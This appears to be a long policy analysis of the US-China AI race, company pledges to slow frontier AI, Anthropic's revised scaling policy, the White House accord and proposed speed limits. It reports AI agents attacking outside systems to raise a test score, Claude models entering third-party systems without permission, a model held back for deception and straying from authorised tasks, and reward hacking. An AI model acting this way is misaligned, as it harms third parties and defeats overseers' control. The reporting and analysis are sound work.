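People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous. It argues that a race would raise the risk of losing control of the AI, of undermining liberal democracy and of war between great powers, because a state that expects to lose everything when its rival finishes has a strong reason to stop the rival first.

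The payoff table shows roughly why this matters. Suppose the payoff of 5 for racing alone ignores a 40% chance of war or loss of control, which would be worth 0. The expected payoff is then 3, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game again, in which mutual trust could be enough for both sides to hold back. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a decisive prize gives each team a reason to hurry.

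The danger of AI can slow a race only if leaders take it into account and fear it more than losing. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. It argues that if the advantage of being first is large enough, either side would launch an unfinished system.

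### What Trump and the companies told Washington

When Trump presented the Action Plan on 23 July 2025, he said America had started the AI race and would win it. He wanted no child to grow up on "a planet controlled by the algorithms of the adversaries", according to Roll Call's *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025). In the transcript in Rev's *Trump AI Action Plan*, he promises "to do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". He acknowledged that AI brought peril as well as progress, but said America should not retreat and had all the more reason to develop it "first and best".

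Trump also said that the United States was getting along very well with China and that he respected President Xi. The contest Trump described was largely commercial. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, quotes him as saying that the greatest threat was "to forfeit the race and force our partners into rival technology". A contest for customers is easier to reconcile with a slowdown than a contest to reach superintelligence first, because two countries could cap the power of their best models and still compete to sell them.

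Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Lawfare. Imperfect alignment means that an AI's goals don't quite match people's. Vance warned that if America paused for safety, people could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Both men were telling the public that slowing down alone would end very badly. Neither remark shows how they would act if China slowed down too.

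OpenAI (2025) had made some of the same arguments that March, when the White House asked for advice on the Action Plan. It said the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. It considered the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 important as a measure of how close the competition was, "not because of its capabilities", which were at best equal to those of several American models. OpenAI cited China in arguing for each of its main requests.

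| What OpenAI wanted | Its argument about China |
|---|---|
| Federal protection from state AI laws | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones |
| The right to train on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use the material anyway |
| Faster permits and public support for data centres | Investors will otherwise put their money into projects that China shapes |
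| Export rules that spread American AI | The world should build on democratic technology |
| Quicker government adoption of AI | China has ambitious targets for its own government |

Some of this is reasonable, since a state attorney general would find it harder to enforce a law against a company in Hangzhou. The copyright argument is much weaker. OpenAI wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" without fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some uses of protected work without permission. Licences would have been expensive, but it is hard to see why that cost alone would have decided the race.

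OpenAI's 2025 proposal included some safety work. OpenAI suggested that companies voluntarily test models at secure federal sites and that the government coordinate standards for guarding against national security risks. But companies that took part would be protected from state rules on frontier model security. The proposal also didn't include a cap on the growth of frontier capability, which OpenAI had floated in 2023.

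Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* pointed out that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before it became well known. OpenAI said America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing", while Trump said four months later that America was ahead "very substantially", but both concluded that AI companies needed freedom to train on copyrighted work and protection from state laws.

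Anthropic (2025) had sent its recommendations a week before OpenAI. It began with support for strengthening "America's dominance and leadership" in AI, but its requests differed from OpenAI's. *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists more government testing of models, stricter export controls, better security at AI companies and 50 gigawatts of new power, about 4% of American grid capacity.

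Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized the company's position for Congress that June. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, Clark (2025) said that winning the race was "a necessary but not sufficient achievement" because America also had to get safety right. That is more careful than OpenAI's language, but a company that considers winning necessary can't easily slow down while its rivals continue.

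People who agree that America must win can still want different policies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called selling advanced chips to China "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology around the world. Whatever policies they favor, people who want America to win the race are unlikely to propose that it slow down first.

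### The 2018 warning

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that both the story of a race and an actual race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They said the story reflected real changes, as companies competed for a small pool of talent and states such as China announced ambitious goals. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) took up the warning and argued that a race makes precautions and cooperation between research groups less likely, whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

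Part of the warning has held up well. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies have cited competition with China to argue against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could make America fall behind. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".

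AI companies could also use talk of a race to seek money. Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later decided that this was just a sales pitch.

Talk of a race also came from outside the Republican Party and the companies that wanted fewer rules. Under Biden, fear of losing to China helped motivate export controls on chips. *Against racing to AGI* notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

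It is harder to show that the rhetoric made companies less careful. They were also competing for customers, staff and investment, which would have pushed them in the same direction even without talk of China. The rhetoric also doesn't always persuade lawmakers. Ted Cruz argued in May 2025 that America should beat China by out-innovating it instead of burdening developers with rules, but two months later the Senate voted 99–1 against his proposed ban on state AI laws.

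### Is China running the same race?

In a 2025 article in The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke went further and argued that China was not racing to AGI at all. They said that most of the country's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon, and that its leaders had not made it a national priority. They wrote that Beijing wanted AI to raise productivity across the economy, and they saw no sign of a huge state project to build AGI. They argued that the real race was between American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to resist regulation.

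A Transformer article adds some later evidence. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralize control of computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably need. But most of the article is based on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not a fully independent check on his view.

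Others agree with him, at least for now. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), published that October, judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and urged the United States not to provoke it. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* questions the idea of a single finish line and describes the two countries as competing in several areas at once while following different paths.

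Critics of this view can point to what Chinese leaders and companies have said. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to "secure a competitive edge in AI" (quoted in Wong, 2025, *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative centred on the US and China*). The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* (2025) goes further, claiming that the Communist Party sees AI as "a geopolitical race for control" and gives its companies plenty of capital and freedom to win it.

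Xi's remark and the 2030 goal are good evidence that China wants to be a leader in AI, but neither mentions AGI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that the countries are rivals. The ambitions of Chinese companies are better evidence against their argument, because private developers could race without an order from Beijing.

Transformer answers that Chinese developers spend much less. Zhipu, for example, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This gap is less reassuring than it seems because DeepSeek came close to the best American models without spending on that scale.

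China's restraint may also come from necessity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese labs because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. If the shortage ends, their strategy could change quickly.

Even if China isn't racing, America's lead is so short that Chinese companies could catch up during a long US pause just by improving their models for ordinary commercial reasons. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore a much better reason to seek an agreement with China than to pause without one.

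American rhetoric could change what China wants. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it describes how expectations would turn an assurance game into a race. British experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* also warned that the idea of an arms race could become self-fulfilling.

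### Which game fits AI?

Whether the race is better described as an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma depends mostly on the size of the prize. The assurance game is a fair description if followers can copy each advance within months, because racing while others hold back then brings only a temporary profit. The prisoner's dilemma fits better if a small lead can turn into permanent dominance, perhaps because the best AI speeds up the building of even better AI. America's short lead over China suggests the prize has been modest so far, though this could change as AI takes over more AI research.

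Leaders' beliefs about the danger matter almost as much. A government should value racing alone much less if it expects a lone winner to face a high chance of catastrophe than if it expects to stay in control. Hegseth's remark suggests he thinks the danger is fairly low.

A player's behaviour would show which game it is in better than its speeches would. In an assurance game, a player that intends to slow down benefits if its rival believes it, so it should be willing to let inspectors in. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player would rather inspect its rival and hide its own work. The clearest test would be how a player responds to good evidence that its rival has slowed down, because only a player in an assurance game would slow down too.

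If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right, Washington has had some evidence of this kind since 2025 and has not slowed down. That doesn't prove it is in a prisoner's dilemma, because officials may not believe the evidence or may worry that China will change course. American companies also compete with one another, and news from Beijing would not relieve that pressure.

The prisoner's dilemma seems to fit the companies better, because the winner would keep most of the profit from a breakthrough but share the harm from a disaster with everyone else. The assurance game seems to fit the two governments slightly better, because each would suffer a large part of any catastrophe and China has not begun a crash programme to reach AGI. That is only a guess, since nobody outside the two leaderships knows how they value a lead.

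The two governments may also have different payoffs. If Washington values racing alone at 5 and Beijing values it at 3, Washington will race whatever it expects Beijing to do. Beijing will race too once it realises this, so reassuring Beijing would achieve nothing. A penalty large enough to make Washington slow down could lead Beijing to slow down as well, provided Beijing could see that the penalty had worked.

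## Can rival AI companies agree to slow down?

If the leading AI companies are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, one company's promise to hold back should weaken as its rivals press on, and a shared promise should need a penalty for breaking it. The events of 2026 mostly fit this pattern. In February, Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise, partly because of competition. In September, the heads of the four biggest AI developers all said, within nine hours of each other, that progress should slow. By early December, the companies had agreed to let outsiders check their safety work, but no agreement limited how fast their models could improve.

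### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out the safeguards its models would need at each level of dangerous capability. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). PC Gamer quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. The commitment did not depend on what rivals did.

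Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. It separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt regardless of what others do from a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry. The most demanding recommendation covers AI that can dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Its developer should be able to argue strongly that neither a hostile state nor a malicious employee would become much more likely to cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own.

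Anthropic described its reason for withdrawing the promise as a "collective action problem". If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore withdrew its promise because it expected pressure from a reckless rival, as a player in a prisoner's dilemma would.

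In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation, only part of which concerned rivals. Capability thresholds had proved much harder to judge than the company expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to meet. It cited a RAND report that judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company put more weight on "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

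This is the clearest link between the deregulatory turn and a weaker company promise. But it is Anthropic's own account, and a convenient one, because it puts much of the blame on Washington and rivals. Thresholds would have been difficult to judge regardless of what either did. Anthropic had also met its existing safeguards since May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost, so the promise had not yet been very expensive to keep.

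In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals, a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside review of those reports in some circumstances. It also promised to follow the industry recommendations when it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same. A conditional promise suits an assurance game, in which the best move is to copy your rival, but it depends on being able to see what the rival is doing and on the promise not changing. By 8 July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

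*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This looks like the carelessness the race models predict, although executives also ignore warnings for reasons other than haste to beat a rival.

### From the employee letter to 12 September

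In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief scientists, co-founders and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Pacing the frontier means limiting how fast capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up, without halting development.

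The signatories said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). This is less than the title suggests, because they left open when to slow down. Fortune suggested that the careful wording might reflect the political climate. Over the previous two months, the Trump administration had restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with few published rules.

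Some signatories were blunter. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said survival required a coordinated slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Critics called the letter naive about China, or an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. They also asked why companies needed Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

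Much of this alarm came from the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, attacked outside companies' systems without anyone asking them to. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause model training. He told a podcast that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare. This was a change for Altman, who had been a leading advocate of going faster, and it came before the better-known events of September.

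On Saturday 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the danger to humanity, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Amodei's rivals responded the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. He had signed the 2023 pause letter but stayed out of the industry's more recent calls. Altman agreed early that afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the essay's direction was correct, though the details needed working through.

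These three short social media posts committed their writers to nothing. They still matter a little, because eighteen months earlier OpenAI was telling the White House that America's narrow lead over China called for fewer restraints. If the companies were in an assurance game, where each would slow down if it expected the others to, hearing every rival say that it wanted to slow down might be most of what they needed. It would change nothing if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, because each company would gain by racing whatever the others did.

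### Amodei's two reasons and three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build the next generation. He also thought this recursive self-improvement, if left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

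His other reason was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. It had done little economic damage, but he argued that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is his own judgement. His claim that the problem was not limited to OpenAI is better supported. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into third-party systems without permission, and a testing incident at Meta.

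Amodei said he had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. He compared this to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models show many of the faults that safety researchers want to understand. He believed that even an extra year or two before AI became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment.

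His plan has three steps, which do not have to happen strictly in order.

| Step | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company | Anthropic has begun; OpenAI has said it will follow |
| Coordination among democracies | Companies, with help from their governments | Voluntary accord on safety checks; no limit on pace |
| Global coordination | Governments, including China's | A hotline for reporting incidents, announced around the Trump-Xi summit; no limit on pace |

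Embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with lasting, employee-like access to an AI company, were the only measure Anthropic committed to on its own. Under Amodei's proposal, they would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training methods and its finished products. Altman called this a "great idea".

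Evaluators would provide some of the monitoring that a slowdown needs, but a company could give them full access and keep training as fast as before. Limits on what Amodei called "the rate of unchecked AI progress" come only in the second step, which depends on everyone else taking part. Anthropic had made the same distinction in February between what it would do alone and what it would do only if others did too.

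Amodei also wants more time than his second step could provide. He wrote that democracies could not slow down by more than their lead over China without letting Chinese projects pull ahead. In June, David Sacks estimated that lead at six to nine months. If that is about right, companies in democracies could not safely give researchers the extra year or two on their own, and most of the benefit would depend on China joining.

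### Should companies set their own limits?

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, thought Amodei was sincere. But he argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that every proposal in Amodei's essay happened to benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise any that got in its way. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and concluded from this that the industry should not design its own rules, however good its leaders' intentions.

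Karpf's sharpest criticism was of the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replied that the government requires bank supervisors and backs the requirement with the threat of severe fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator doing similar work for a fifth of that would eventually apply for a job there. An evaluator paid as well as Anthropic's staff would depend on the same funders as the company. He thought the relationship would probably resemble the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, its auditor before the company collapsed. The writer SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, similarly complained that METR, the non-profit Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot take away.

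The point about authority seems right to me as a matter of design, because an inspector is a weak check on a company that can make them leave.

Karpf's other arguments are weaker. Auditors in many industries find problems even though they earn less than the people they audit. An evaluator working inside the company should also learn much more than an outsider reading its published reports. And it is a little unfair to say Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because the essay called on governments to require the same access at other frontier companies. But the February revision supports Karpf's main worry, because Anthropic rewrote a voluntary promise after finding that circumstances had changed.

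### Antitrust law, share sales and Sacks's dare

An agreement between rival AI companies to slow down together may be illegal, though each company is free to slow down on its own. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". As Lawfare explains, courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification. Those include agreements to restrict output, which a pause among AI developers could resemble.

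The antitrust problem is worse for a well-designed pause. To hold, a pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, and each of these details makes it look more like an agreement among competitors about when to release products. Amodei accepted that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before working on safety.

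Antitrust law is probably a real obstacle to companies agreeing on a shared limit on the pace of AI development, but it is a poor excuse for most other inaction, since it does not stop a company from delaying its own model or letting in evaluators. If Congress set the limit, companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other, which would remove most of the antitrust difficulty. The bills that might have done this had stalled or had little chance of passing.

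The two leading companies were also raising enormous sums. In its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Reuters reporting that Basu summarises. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Karpf wrote in September that Amodei's concern was probably genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay the sale. Anthropic's shares began trading in November.

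Altman did delay OpenAI's public offering. In an interview released on 12 September, he said the company would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. He later said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". Delaying an offering costs a company more than posting on social media. But OpenAI was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and they will expect growth too. Going public may even help safety, if officials are right that securities law gives outside audits legal force.

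Late on 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, it would show that the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt.

The dare is a strong challenge on smaller steps, since nothing prevented either company from adding a few weeks of testing to each model. It is a weaker test of whether a company sincerely wants a long slowdown, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma can want everyone to slow down and still lose by going first. Sacks himself argued that day that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, which implies that a company that took his dare very far would be making a mistake.

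### The White House accord

The government responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed on 29 September. The name overstates the contents. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.

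The accord calls for four layers of checks on frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems it should not
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems

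The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it states that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks described it as the companies "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump.

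The accord adds the outside check that the 2024 Seoul commitments lacked, but it is weaker than they were on stopping training. Its four layers do not include a level of danger at which training must end or any limit on speed, so a company could pass every audit while improving its models faster than it did the year before.

In December, the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The auditors will therefore start about a month before the standards arrive, and until then each company will presumably rely on its own idea of good controls.

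### Amodei's November proposals

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He argued that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. The proposal answers part of Karpf's objection, because evaluators required by law would be much harder to remove.

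Amodei also announced two voluntary measures, described in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to give itself time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment work. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

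The other measure is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. If the company trained such a model every three months, and all its progress came from the latest one, the wait would lengthen each cycle by about 15%. The true effect must be smaller, because staff can keep working and older models can still be used during the wait.

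Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable. He repeated that Anthropic's aim was a "race to the top", in which one company's responsible practices put pressure on others to copy them, and he admitted that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported several of the legal proposals but thought this was a bad trade-off. In his view, Anthropic's example encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety, and the best current safety practice is still "woefully inadequate". Companies can copy each other's use of evaluators and waiting periods, as Amodei describes, but they can also copy the habit of releasing a stronger model every few months.

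### How would anyone measure the pace?

A limit on the pace of AI development requires a way to measure that pace, and the companies do not agree on one. Computing power is the traditional measure, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed under the threshold in Biden's old reporting rule, while some of them set records.

On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

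Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. The model reads a passage and, before each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), gives a probability to every possible next one. The score depends on the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

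Suppose a model gives the three words of a short phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a perplexity floor that developers agree not to go below until they have shown that doing so is safe.

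A perplexity limit would capture gains from better algorithms, which a compute limit misses. Developers can also calculate perplexity during pretraining, long before anyone can test whether the finished model could help with a weapon.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December, in the same post that revealed how little compute most Claude models had used. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can greatly improve a model's performance on long pieces of work without making it much better at predicting text. A company at the perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its models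 through more reinforcement learning, which might be worse for safety because a model trained for rewards can learn to cheat to get them.

A company could game the test simply by leaving anything that resembles the test passages out of the training data, which would make the model look weaker than it was. An embedded evaluator with access to the training data might notice, so the two proposals fit together better than the companies' argument might suggest.

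Kaplan's objections seem strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only measure, but it could still be one of several. Each company has some reason to prefer a measure that restricts its rivals more than itself, which is another argument for using several. Anthropic's 14-day wait mostly avoids this problem by limiting time instead of ability, although someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier.

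### What has slowed?

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. This is good evidence that a company acting alone will sometimes hold back a product it has already paid to build. But the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so customers waited about six weeks at most.

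Anthropic had introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the week before. It reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had both scored about 21%. The best score in October 2025 was 2.5%.

METR's figures show no slowdown either. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), published on 20 November, measures models by the length of the tasks they complete in half of their attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. At that rate, it grows by about 30% in six weeks, a rough guide to how much progress Anthropic's training delay might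 postpone, and by about 9% in the 14-day waiting period.

METR also looked at pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, using data OpenAI had published about its own models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI's models were therefore improving much faster by the measure the company wants to use for a speed limit.

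This does not show that the September statements were empty. Companies had probably done much of the work on the November models before Amodei's essay appeared, and the delayed Anthropic model does not exist yet. If the companies meant what they said, the gaps between new models should lengthen during 2027 and METR's doubling time should start to rise, at several companies, not just the most worried one. So far, the frontier as a whole has not measurably slowed. OpenAI has paused training once, after an accident, and put off one release and one share sale. Anthropic has postponed one training run.

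## Can the United States and China agree to slow down?

The last step of Amodei's plan is a global agreement, which only governments can make. The United States and China matter most because almost all frontier AI comes from these two countries. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. They agreed to hold talks about AI, set up a channel to warn each other of accidents, and keep people involved in major military decisions. They set no limit on how fast either country may develop AI, and in September both governments had publicly dismissed a slowdown.

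### What each government wanted in 2025

On 26 July 2025, three days after Trump's AI Action Plan came out, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. It called for common technical standards, help for poorer countries and a larger role for the United Nations. On safety, it proposed systems for testing AI risks, a widely accepted governance framework and sharing information about threats. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and complained about chip shortages.

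The Chinese plan contains no limit on the pace of development, and much of it is about spreading AI faster. China was asking for a say in the rules and better access to the technology, which suits a country that cannot freely buy the best chips. The statement China signed in Paris that February had not committed it to a slowdown either.

Under the American plan, US officials were to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. On 24 September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by such bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would develop an AI system to help verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons. The administration could therefore accept international checks on biological weapons, but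 it did not want them on AI.

### Chip controls

American policy on selling chips to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits. It reversed that decision in July and arranged in August to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200, with 25% going to the US government.

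Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chips, and he thought China was "probably many years behind".

That month the Commerce Department also acted to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting American chips in other countries and using them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the limits on shipping chips. The rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for five more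 countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

Export controls are meant to slow frontier AI only in China. They may give American companies more room to slow down, but they may also make it harder for Beijing to believe that an American proposal for joint restraint is about safety. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. That could make a later agreement harder to check, because American sellers know how many chips they have shipped to China but not how many chips Chinese factories have made.

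### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two sides planned a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent told CNBC that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because America was ahead, and that keeping this lead was "of utmost importance".

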